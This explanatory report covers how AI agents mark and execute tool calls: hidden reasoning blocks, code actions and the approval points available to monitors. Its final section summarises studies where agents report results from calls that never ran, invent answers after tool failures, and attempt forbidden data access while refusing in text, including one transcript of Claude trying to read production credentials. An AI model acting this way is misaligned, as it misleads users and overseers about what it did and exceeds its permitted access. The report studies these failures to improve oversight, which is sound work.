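Anthropic's newer models, starting with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, keep all thinking from earlier turns in context by default. Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the thinking from the current turn. For these models, the service removes older thinking blocks when the user sends a new message but leaves the tool calls and their results in place.

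If the user then asks the calendar agent why it deleted an entry, one of these older models has to infer a reason from its calls. The explanation may be sensible, but the model can't check it against the reasoning it wrote at the time.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, handle reasoning more openly. *Interleaved Thinking* explains how to run two of them, Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax-M2, on vLLM, a program for serving models. Each model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of tokens, much as gpt-oss does with its harmony channels. The developer names two parsers when starting the server, one for reasoning and one for calls. Both parsers have to place the end of the reasoning at the same point, since a call written inside the reasoning might otherwise go unnoticed.

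In vLLM's sample code, the application copies the model's reasoning into the next request, in a plain text field beside the tool call. The field is unsigned, so the server couldn't detect whether a developer had corrected, shortened or omitted the reasoning. The application's request and the template that turns the messages into a prompt determine what earlier reasoning reaches the model.

| | Claude | Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax-M2 in vLLM |
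|---|---|---|
| Form of the reasoning | Separate block with an encrypted copy | Plain text in a separate field |
| Can the developer edit it? | No | Yes |
| Who decides what stays in context? | Mostly Anthropic's service, by model | The application and the prompt template |

The open format lets a developer read all the reasoning, but anyone who can edit the log can also change the reasoning. Claude's signature protects the encrypted copy from tampering, but only Anthropic can read that copy.

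### Who can read the reasoning beside a call

Claude 3.7 returned its reasoning in full. With Claude 4, Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarize long reasoning, and reported at the time that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need it. Developers who wanted the raw text could contact the sales team. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* still listed this option for "rare cases" with Claude 4 models.

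By November 2026, the only readable reasoning was a summary, and no display setting returned the raw text. The summary is off by default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview and all the Claude 5 models, including Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On these models, a thinking block arrives with a signature and an empty text field unless the developer requests the summary. Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting the summary is that the answer starts to arrive sooner, and that it withholds the raw text to prevent misuse.

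Earlier models could write some of their reasoning between tool calls as ordinary text, which the developer received. Starting with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, that reasoning always goes into thinking blocks, so more of it is hidden than the defaults alone would suggest.

Seven recent models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, can also write progress updates, which are short notes immediately before a tool call on what the model has just found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixing a login fault writes that the code never refreshes an expired token and that it is editing `auth.py` to add the refresh. Progress updates and reasoning have the same block type, and the developer's `display` setting determines which of the two is readable.

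| `display` setting | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| `omitted` (default) | Empty | Empty |
| `updates` (beta) | Empty | Summary |
| `summarized` | Summary | Summary, with nothing to distinguish it from reasoning |

A monitor could use progress updates because they put a statement of intent right beside an action, but the model writes them for the person watching and can skip them. It also writes fewer of them at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, when a person would most want a guide to what the agent is doing.

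A developer can still learn a good deal about the model's thinking by requesting summaries of it. The calls and their arguments always arrive in full, and the response includes the number of tokens the model used for thinking. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer is less reliable, because several current models may refuse. Some thinking blocks are unreadable under every setting because Anthropic has redacted them for safety.

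A monitor outside Anthropic therefore reads either a second model's paraphrase of the reasoning or no reasoning. A paraphrase may keep the main ideas but lose a detail that matters for a particular call, such as which of two identifiers the reasoning referred to. How much these limits matter depends on whether reading reasoning makes a monitor more accurate, which researchers have tested directly.

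### A thought sent as a tool call

Before Claude could think between tool calls, Anthropic gave it a tool for reasoning at those points. The tool, described in *The "think" tool*, takes one argument, a string called `thought`. According to the description given to the model, using the tool will not obtain new information or change the database, but will "just append the thought to the log".

A thought sent as a tool call has a name, arguments and an ID, like any other call. The scaffold dispatches it and returns a result, but nothing outside the agent changes. ReAct's agent did much the same in ALFWorld when it sent lines beginning with "think" to the game and got "OK." back. A scaffold that asked the user to approve every call would also ask them to approve thoughts, unless the developer had exempted the tool by name. One advantage is that anyone reading the log can see the full thought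 in the call's arguments, rather than a summary.

Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's policy. The score, pass^*k*, is the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. A high score at *k* = 5 therefore requires consistency. One set-up in the airline tests added a prompt with worked examples of using the tool.

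| Set-up | Airline, *k* = 1 | Airline, *k* = 5 | Retail, *k* = 1 | Retail, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither form of thinking | 0.332 | 0.100 | 0.783 | 0.583 |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.160 | 0.770 | 0.548 |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.100 | 0.812 | 0.626 |
| Think tool and prompt | 0.584 | 0.340 | Not reported | Not reported |

The post's text gives slightly different airline figures for *k* = 1: 0.570 for the tool and prompt against 0.370 for the baseline. The improvement is large either way, but it is hard to attribute to the tool because the prompt showed the model how to check the rules on cancellations and baggage, and Anthropic reported no run that used the prompt without the tool. On its own, the tool did about as well as extended thinking on single attempts at the airline tasks, and no better than the baseline at *k* = 5. The retail results are better evidence for the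 tool, since it beat both alternatives there without any special prompt.

Anthropic also added a version of the tool to its setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark for software repair. Scores averaged 1.6% higher in the 30 runs with the tool than in the 144 without it. The difference was small but statistically significant.

Anthropic has since added a note to the post that recommends extended thinking instead in most cases, because it is better integrated and performs better. The change makes sense because interleaved thinking now lets the model stop and consider a result without a tool. When Anthropic introduced the think tool for that purpose, extended thinking took place before the model began its response. Anthropic had already dropped a "planning tool", probably this one, from its SWE-bench set-up for Claude 4. For τ-bench, however, it still prompted Claude 4 to write down its thoughts as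 it worked, separately from its usual thinking mode.

### The calendar example with a change of plan

Suppose the calendar agent also has a `read_events` tool, which returns the full details of a day's entries. As before, the user asks it to cancel the duplicate of Tuesday's meeting.

| Block | Content | What the developer receives by default |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | "Both entries have the same title and time. `evt_18` is the later one, so I'll probably delete it, but I should read the details first." | Empty text and a signature |
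| Tool call | `read_events`, with Tuesday's date | Everything |
| Tool result | `evt_17` has no room and no replies. `evt_18` has a room and six acceptances. | The application supplied it |
| Thinking | "Everyone has accepted `evt_18`. Deleting it would cancel the meeting they plan to attend, so `evt_17` is the one to remove." | Empty text and a signature |
| Tool call | `delete_event`, with `evt_17` | Everything |
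| Tool result | Deleted | The application supplied it |
| Text | "I removed the entry that nobody had replied to and kept the one with the room." | Everything |

The agent planned in the first thinking block to delete `evt_18`, but it deleted `evt_17`. The second thinking block explains the change. Claude 3.7 could have made the same two calls, but it would have written no second thinking block, and someone reading the log might reasonably have taken the deletion for a mistake. A current model does write the second block, but with the default settings the developer sees only that the agent read the calendar and then deleted the original entry.

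The format shows the order of the steps and labels each block by type, so software can separate reasoning, calls and answers. The commit boundary is the same as in function calling. The separation is less dependable with thinking turned off. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 then occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, which an application looking for call blocks would miss.

The format doesn't mark the decision. The first thinking block contains a tentative choice the agent later abandoned and the second contains one it carried out, but both blocks have the same type. For models that write progress updates, even an empty thinking block before a call is ambiguous, because under the default setting it could stand for either reasoning or a note to the user.

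## How agents that act by writing code mark an action

With function calling, an agent that removes duplicate meetings writes one call for each deletion. It could instead write a code action, a short program that the scaffold runs to read the calendar, find the duplicates and delete them all. The program can call several tools, and later calls can depend on results returned earlier in the run.

### CodeAct and its comparison with text and JSON

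Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed CodeAct, a design in which every action on the environment is a piece of Python. In one prompt, they tell the model to put code between an opening and a closing `execute` tag. In their main experiment, they used the labels "Action:" and "End Action". In both cases the scaffold extracts the text between two fixed markers, much as a ReAct parser does, and passes it to a Python interpreter. The model receives the interpreter's output, including any error message, as the observation and can then write a corrected program.

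Most earlier systems of this kind wrote one program for the whole task and could not revise it. A CodeAct agent can run a single line, read the result and then write the next. Its prompt also includes an instruction to attempt fewer things at a time instead of putting too much code in one block. The larger the block, the more the model commits to before it sees a result.

Wang and colleagues compared code with JSON and plain text on 17 models. The first test needed only single calls, such as adding a meeting with John to a calendar, so the three formats differed in little more than punctuation. For most models, code did about as well as the other formats or better, but a November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with code.

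The second test had 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel. The models saw no worked examples and had up to ten turns. The same version of GPT-4 got the best results:

| Format | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 74.4% | 5.5 |
| JSON | 52.4% | 7.6 |
| Text | 53.7% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that using code solved up to 20 percentage points more tasks with up to 30% fewer actions. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but two of those 12 were ties, one at zero. No open model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format. The prompts for JSON and text allowed only one tool at a time, while the programs could use loops and pass results from one tool to another. The experiment is therefore good evidence that combining tool calls helps, but weaker evidence that Python is a better way to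 write them.

### What later comparisons found

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON calls on 14 newer models, using 309 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL v4. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 models, but its average over all 14 was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6%. The average was lower because three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini) often wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed a line break. Python rejected those programs, and the three models' scores fell by 20 to 27 points. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON.

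Code also helped with large batches. When a task needed 100 independent lookups, Claude Sonnet 5 always made all of them when it wrote a program, but never when it used JSON calls. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 as JSON calls, so this limit doesn't apply to every model.

The tools in these tests returned only the arguments they received. In one task, the model had to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circumference tool, calculated the circumference separately in Python, and passed that figure to the next tool. The benchmark thus measured whether models could write the right calls, but not how well their programs would handle real results.

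Real tool results are harder to handle because the model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that declaring the form of each tool's results in advance changed success rates by up to 40 points for some agents, but not for others.

The benefit also depends on the task. *E-Bench* (2026) found that one block of code could replace a long series of calls without losing accuracy, on tasks where the models always chose to use code. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), Patel and colleagues report that restricting software-repair agents to code changed their pass rates by less than three points.

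Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide to its version of the design, reports results from internal tests. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, using code reduced billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which each turn needs only one or two sequential calls, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. For recent models, then, savings on long or repetitive work are a stronger reason to use code than a general gain in accuracy.

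### What starts a program and who sees its calls

Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for building agents, closely resembles CodeAct. According to the library's reference guide, *Agents*, agents write their tool calls in Python by default. In the source code, the scaffold looks for a program between a pair of `code` tags and uses the closing tag as a stop sequence. If the output doesn't end with that tag, the scaffold adds it before parsing.

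This step doesn't check why generation stopped. A program cut off at the token limit would also get a closing tag, and if the cut came after a complete line, the truncated program could be valid Python and run.

The library records the whole program as one call to a tool named `python_interpreter`, with no separate entries for the calls inside it. It passes this record to the application before running the code, so an application that reads the agent's steps as a stream could inspect the program first. After the code runs, the model reads the program's printed output and its last value.

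In Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, Claude writes a program and calls a code execution tool to run it in an isolated container hosted by Anthropic, separate from the developer's tools. When the program reaches one of those tools, it pauses, and the developer's application receives an ordinary tool call with a `caller` field that identifies the run it came from. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues. The application therefore receives every call to its tools, while Claude receives only the program's final output.

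Anthropic lets programs call only the tools that the developer lists. A developer could let programs read the calendar but keep `delete_event` for direct calls, so Claude would have to request each deletion itself. Tools in strict mode don't work with programmatic calling, so constrained decoding can't guarantee the form of the arguments. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) raises the related concern that tool output can flow straight into running code and bypass the usual checks on arguments.

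A pause for a tool call also has a time limit. If the application doesn't return a result within about four minutes, the program gets a timeout error, and Claude typically retries the call. A person asked to approve a payment could take longer. If the application makes the payment but returns the result too late, it could pay again when Claude retries.

Many of the tools that agents use come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external systems. Anthropic's post *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) proposes presenting these tools to the model as files of code. The model opens only the files it needs, which in Anthropic's example cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Loops and conditions run outside the model, and intermediate results stay there unless the program logs or returns them. The scaffold can also replace email addresses with placeholders,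 so the real addresses go from a spreadsheet to a sales database without entering the model's context. This protects privacy, but it also keeps the model from noticing a wrong address.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, introduced its version, Code Mode, in September 2025 (Varda and Pai, *Code Mode*). The model gets a single tool that runs code in a sandbox with no general internet access. Each call in the model's program goes back to the agent's software, which sends it to the right MCP server. When the program ends, its printed output goes to the agent.

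Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a later version that keeps a numbered log of these calls. The software marks each call as `executing` before the call starts and as `applied` after recording its result. Developers can require a person's approval for particular tools. When the program reaches a call to one of these tools, it stops, and the application can show the user the exact arguments. After approval, the program restarts from the top and uses the recorded results instead of repeating the calls it has already made.

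An agent can also use Code Mode through an MCP server that runs the programs itself. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, the agent's scaffold then makes one outer call and gets back only the final result. A scaffold that asks the user to approve every tool call will therefore ask once for the whole program, so Cloudflare tells developers to put permissions and approvals inside the tools, before any side effects. The feature is on by default for all Cloudflare portals, which combine several MCP servers, according to *Code mode for MCP server portals* (Cloudflare, 2026).

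| Design | What starts the run | Who sees each call in the program | What the model reads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | Text between `code` tags | No one, unless the program or tool records it | Printed text and the last value |
| Programmatic tool calling | A call to the code execution tool | The developer's application | The final output |
| Code Mode in the agent's own software | A call to the `codemode` tool | The software that runs the program | The final result |
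| Code Mode on an MCP server | A call to the server's `code` tool | The server, but not the agent's scaffold | The final result |

### One dispatch, many effects

In a later Cloudflare post also titled *Code Mode*, Carey writes that "the code acts as a compact plan". The program is also the action, because once the scaffold starts it, an interpreter carries out the plan without calling the model again.

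In the notation used earlier, the parser ξ turned the model's output into an action. Here it returns a program *P*, and the *i*th tool call depends on the results *r* of the calls before it:

*a*ᵢ = *P*(*r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁)

If the program contains four deletions with fixed identifiers, a reader can list all four before it runs. But if it searches the calendar and deletes whatever matches, the code specifies only the rule for deletion, and the calendar's contents determine which events are deleted and how many. *RubricRefine* (2026), which proposes refining such programs before execution, describes them as able to "branch on observed values".

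Writing actions as code changes the four moments of an action. The model may settle on the rule without considering `evt_18`. Emission produces the program. Dispatch then happens at two levels, when the scaffold sends the program to the interpreter and when the running program sends each call to a tool. In smolagents, the commit boundary for every deletion is normally the start of the program. Anthropic's and Cloudflare's designs allow another check at each call, when the arguments are known.

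Both the program and each call it makes can have explicit boundaries. The program contains the rule that determines the calls, but not all of their arguments. A monitor can read the arguments in each call, but it also needs the program and the earlier results to tell why the call was made.

A program can also contain reasoning in its comments, which follow a `#` in Python and don't affect what the code does. In the circumference task from Patel and colleagues, the script has the approximate value in a comment beside the line that computes it. A parser treats the comment as part of the action, so a monitor that receives only actions still gets some of the model's reasoning. But the comment may not match the code. For example, it could describe keeping the meeting with the most replies when the code keeps whichever entry comes first.

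Printed text also needs to be read carefully. A model can write `print("All duplicates deleted")` before any code has run, and the interpreter will put that sentence in the observation. Unlike an observation invented in ReAct, this one comes from a program that ran, but the sentence is still the model's prediction of what would happen.

### A loop that fails on the third of four events

Suppose the user now asks the calendar agent to remove every duplicate this week. The agent has a tool for listing events and writes this program:

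```python
# Keep the first entry for each meeting and delete later copies
seen = set()
for event in list_events("this week"):
    key = (event["title"], event["start"])
    if key in seen:
        delete_event(event["id"])
        print("Deleted", event["id"])
    seen.add(key)
```

The calendar contains four later copies: `evt_18`, `evt_22`, `evt_26` and `evt_31`. The program deletes the first two. The third deletion fails because a colleague owns `evt_26`, and the tool raises an error that stops the program. `evt_31` remains, although the program could have deleted it.

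The first deletion was also a mistake, because `evt_18` was the entry with the room and six acceptances. `list_events` may have returned those details, but its result went to the program, which compared only titles and start times.

The information the model gets about the failure depends on the scaffold and on how the program prints its progress. With smolagents, the model would get the error and the two lines already printed. If the program had left all its printing until the end, the model would get only the error, with no sign that two events were gone.

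An error doesn't always stop a program. In Anthropic's example of a failed tool, the application returns the error as text for the program to handle. If `delete_event` returned its refusal as ordinary text, this loop would print "Deleted evt_26" without checking that text, then delete `evt_31` and finish normally. The model would then report four deletions when there had been three.

Partial execution can also happen when every tool works. Anthropic limits each block of Python in programmatic tool calling to 90 seconds, so a slow loop may stop with some of its work done. In Cloudflare's design, a user who approves deleting two events and rejects deleting a third ends the run, but the first two stay deleted unless someone rolls them back separately.

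Running this program again would do limited harm. It would reread the calendar, fail on `evt_26` again and never reach `evt_31`. If the loop had instead emailed the guests of each cancelled meeting, a second run could have sent the first two messages again. Separate function calls can also leave a task half done, but the model gets a result for each call.

A reviewer's knowledge of the run changes as it goes on:

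| Time | What a reviewer can know | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The program, its comment, and that it may delete events | Which events match, how many there are, and whether a deletion will fail |
| During the run, with each call visible | The list of events, each identifier before its deletion, and the results so far | Whether the remaining deletions will succeed |
| During the run, without visible calls | That the program is running, and perhaps what it has printed | Which deletions have happened |
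| After the run, with only the output | The printed lines and any error that reached the output | Whether the printed lines are true, and which calls printed nothing |
| After the run, with a log of calls | The arguments and recorded result of each call | Whether a call with no recorded result took effect |

The best time to review this program is after `list_events` returns and before the first deletion. With the program and the list of events, a reviewer could work out all four deletions and see that `evt_18` has the room. A scaffold that asks for approval only before the program starts can't show the reviewer that list. A scaffold that pauses at each deletion can, if it includes the earlier results along with the identifier.

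## Experiments comparing what agents write with what they execute

An agent can report an action that never ran, or decline an action that has already run. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often this happens by comparing agents' text with records of their tool calls. Two others compared agents' actions with their plans and with their own judgements of which tools a task needed.

### Results from calls that never ran

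*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 models, most of them now several generations old. The agents used simulated tools to check the weather, manage calendars, look up patient records and place retail orders. Most of these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could work out what a correct run should contain. A program checked which tools ran and with which arguments, what they changed, and whether the values in the final answer came from the right results.

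The agents ran in a ReAct loop with no stop sequence, so a model could keep writing past its action. The parser also gave a line labelled "Final Answer" priority over any action. If the calendar agent wrote an action to delete `evt_18` and, in the same output, a final answer saying the duplicate was gone, the parser would end the run without the deletion being executed. The user would read that the event was gone while it was still on the calendar.

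Fabricated tool use means reporting a tool's result or a completed action when the scaffold executed no such call. Gurram found 469 runs by proprietary models in which no call ran. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer together. All 469 came from an experiment in which the scaffold was supposed to alter one argument of the first call, which it couldn't do in these runs because there was no call.

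In some of these answers, the model left a placeholder or said what it intended to do instead of making a false claim. The table covers seven of the 13 models and shows how often a judge model found a fabricated result.

| Model | Runs without a dispatched call | Fabricated results among them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 of 200 | 131 |
| Hermes 3 (8B) | 126 of 200 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 120 of 200 | 29 |
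| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 of 200 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 of 200 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2 of 200 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | None |

These false reports required both a model that kept writing after its own action and invented a result, and a parser that accepted what it wrote. The models behaved very differently in the same loop. GPT-4o always made a call. GPT-4o mini often ended a run before its call could execute but usually didn't claim a result, while GPT-4.1 mini claimed one in 28 of 30 such runs.

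The interface made a large difference for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this loop and in 93.5% with native function calling. Native function calling also gives the model each tool's argument schema, which this loop left out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parser rule. Gurram suggests fixing the loop within the ReAct format, either by adding a stop sequence after the action or by having the parser reject a final answer when the action before it hasn't run.

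The simulated tools probably did not cause this behavior. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, agents gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

These fabrications are hard to spot from the answers alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of its ordinary runs that Gurram could check. A simple text-matching score accepted 63.4% of its answers because they mentioned the right city or event, while the program that checked the whole run accepted 5.6%. Three annotators also compared 100 answers with short descriptions of the tasks, and in eight cases the majority accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool. Software can easily catch these fabrications by checking whether a log of executed calls contains one that could have produced the reported result.

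### Executing something other than what the model wrote

Gurram also deliberately made emission and dispatch differ. After the model wrote its first call, the scaffold replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one. For example, a request for London's weather became a request for Manchester's, and the agent received Manchester's result. Gurram paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models.

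The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The increase was larger, from 26.3% to 71.0%, in the pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and every call passed validation. In that group, agents failed 186 of the 277 tasks they had solved without the alteration. They rarely noticed the wrong result and repeated the call.

In total, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in at least 152 of them the model had written correct arguments. A reviewer who read only the model's output would have seen the right city in the call and had no reason to doubt the answer. A log therefore needs to include both the arguments the model wrote and the arguments the scaffold executed. Such faults can also happen by accident, when a parser changes a call's arguments while repairing or converting it.

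### Wrong answers after a tool fails

An agent can also give a made-up answer after a real call. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with real files and databases and a local web server. They gave 30 tasks to four agents, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and made a tool fail partway through. Across 2,100 runs, the share that ended in a confident wrong or unsupported answer ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

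The fabrication rate depended more on the kind of failure than on the model. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the system refused access, 13% to 15% did, and most agents reported that they couldn't get the data. In one run, the tool returned half the rows, and the agent added those up and gave total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750.

A follow-up experiment kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% of those with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% of those with an explicit denial. Agents seldom questioned damaged data, repeating the call at most once in 91% of runs with partial or malformed results.

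When Kaynar and colleagues had the agents act without a chain of thought, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. An instruction never to invent data lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not reduce it for partial results, because an agent that hasn't detected missing rows has no cue to apply the instruction.

Unlike the errors in Gurram's study, these leave a log with a call, a result and an answer that follows from the result, so software can't catch them by looking for a missing call. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that compared answers with tool results and prompted agents to correct unsupported answers. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data, where a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows in the log.

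The 38.3% figure is probably an underestimate. Kaynar and colleagues counted all 307 runs where the partial-data fault occurred, including 84 where it changed nothing, for instance because the result already had only one row.

### Forbidden calls followed by a refusal

An agent can also attempt a forbidden tool call and still refuse the request in its closing message. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens. In February 2026 they tested six models with simulated tools from six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Most requests asked for protected data or for actions the agent's role didn't allow, and some used known tricks for getting around safety training. The system prompt was either neutral, included an instruction to check that each action was authorised, or encouraged tool use. The tests produced 17,420 data points, including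 3,887 from legitimate requests used as controls.

Let *F*(*x*) be the set of forbidden calls that the agent attempts in run *x*. The text of a run is safe, written T-safe(*x*), if the final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers planted in the tools. A run counts as a gap when the text is safe and the actions are not:

GAP(*x*) = T-safe(*x*) and *F*(*x*) ≠ ∅

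Fixed rules in code identify the forbidden calls, and a pattern search identifies refusals. Under the safety instructions, 219 runs (about 5%) met this definition, including some from every model. The table gives the percentage for each model.

| Model | Forbidden call, safety instructions | Gap, safety instructions | Gap, tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 7 | 28 |
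| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 40 | 4 | 8 |

Most forbidden calls came with no refusal, so a low gap rate doesn't mean a model is safe. When the prompt encouraged tool use, DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest gap rate of any model because it refused less often, but it still attempted a forbidden call in half of those runs. For someone reading the final message, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful. That share was 79.3% (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2 with tool use encouraged and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the safety instructions.

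Claude's low rates also need a caveat, because with the neutral prompt it used no tool in 74% of runs, and a run without calls can't contain a forbidden one. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they score only the first message after all the tool calls have finished, and a run can last up to ten turns. An agent may fetch a patient's file, realise on reading it that the request is improper, and decline to pass it on. It gets the same score as an agent that contradicts itself by refusing and acting in the same message, even though it has corrected itself, albeit too late to undo the query.

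Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this problem. They note that 167 of the 219 runs contained exactly one forbidden call, and argue that exploration is a poor explanation for those. But a model that recognised a reason to refuse only when it saw the data would also make a single lookup and then refuse. The benchmark shows that a closing refusal is weak evidence that an agent took no forbidden action, but it doesn't measure how often agents refuse and act at the same moment.

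In one transcript, Claude's reasoning before the call identified a role-playing request as an attempt to manipulate it, and Claude wrote that it would not go along. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" permission. The scaffold blocked the calls in that run. A monitor that read the reasoning would have had a warning before the calls, unlike one that waited for the final message.

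### Whether blocking reduces attempts

Cartagena and Teixeira also compared runs in which the scaffold let every call through with runs in which it blocked forbidden ones. Blocking reduced the share of runs in which personal data reached the agent's reply, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on whether agents attempted forbidden calls. The largest difference was 4.5 points, and the experiment could easily have missed effects smaller than 10 to 13 points.

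The design makes that second result almost inevitable. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the scaffold would block calls, so the model could learn this only from a denial. By then it had attempted a forbidden call, and the run counted as unsafe whatever it did next. The result shows that an unannounced block doesn't prevent a first attempt. To test whether blocking reduces later attempts, an experimenter would have to count those made after the first denial, or tell the model about the block in advance.

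### Two follow-ups on refusals

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked whether a model that refuses a request in ordinary chat would also refuse it when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in groups of three. One version had no tools, another offered tools in ordinary wording, and the last offered tools and put more pressure on the model. Their measure takes *R*, the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat, and counts how many led to an unsafe call in the matching run with tools:

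Δ = (number of requests in *R* that led to an unsafe call) / (number of requests in *R*)

The results for five open-weight models are in percent.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Δ, ordinary wording | Δ, pressuring wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
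| Command R7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The highest figure, about 66% for Qwen3-14B, isn't comparable to the gap rates in *Mind the GAP*. Here the refusal and the call come from different runs, so no agent contradicted itself, and no software executed the calls the models wrote. The prompts with tools also ask for specific tools by name, which may itself encourage a call, so the versions differ in more than the presence of tools.

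Refusal rates in chat did not reliably predict behaviour with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Command R7B had the lowest divergence, partly because it seldom used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests with ordinary wording, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety instructions reduced divergence for all five models, to 3% for Gemma but only to 39% for Qwen. Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause of the divergence in the models' internal activity.

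Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, did look for a refusal and a call in the same turn. They gave seven small open-weight models a single tool that fetches a web page and 296 harmful requests, each with an address. When a harmful request led to a call, the same turn also contained a written refusal in 33.6% of cases, ranging from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo. The refusal came after the call, so again it gave no warning before the agent acted.

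Fetching a page changes nothing outside the agent, so Nawal and colleagues measured harm by the answer that followed. On average across the models, 74.5% of the calls led to a harmful answer. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it still gave harmful answers from memory in 64.5% of the runs where it made no call. A monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed these answers.

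Some evidence suggests that refusing in text and declining to call a tool are connected. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved tools. In three models, tool calls for harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points, while the models still made 95% to 99% of the calls that harmless requests required. Training damaged harmless tool use in the other four models, and two stopped calling the tool even to summarise a page. The study is only a pilot, with one training run per model, but it counts against the view that safety training on text has no effect on tool calls.

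### Planners and actors that disagree about the situation

Some scaffolds use separate models for planning and acting. A planner writes a sub-goal, such as moving a box to a certain square, and an actor chooses the individual moves. This clearly separates the plan from the action, but the two models can still interpret the current situation differently.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured this in two kinds of grid puzzle. In one, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. At each handoff, the planner and the actor looked at the same screen and filled in the same form about it, covering such things as which objects were present and whether the conditions for a move held. Neither could read the other's form. If *v*ₚ and *v*ₐ are the two completed forms, a mismatch occurs when

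*v*ₚ[*f*] ≠ *v*ₐ[*f*] for at least one field *f*

When the same model filled both roles, 26.5% of handoffs had a mismatch for Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Misreading the image explains much of this, because the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5% when the models received the grid as text. Random variation explains less. Li and colleagues also sampled each role repeatedly on 300 fixed screens, and for Opus 5, outputs from different roles disagreed 22.8 percentage points more often than repeated outputs from the same role.

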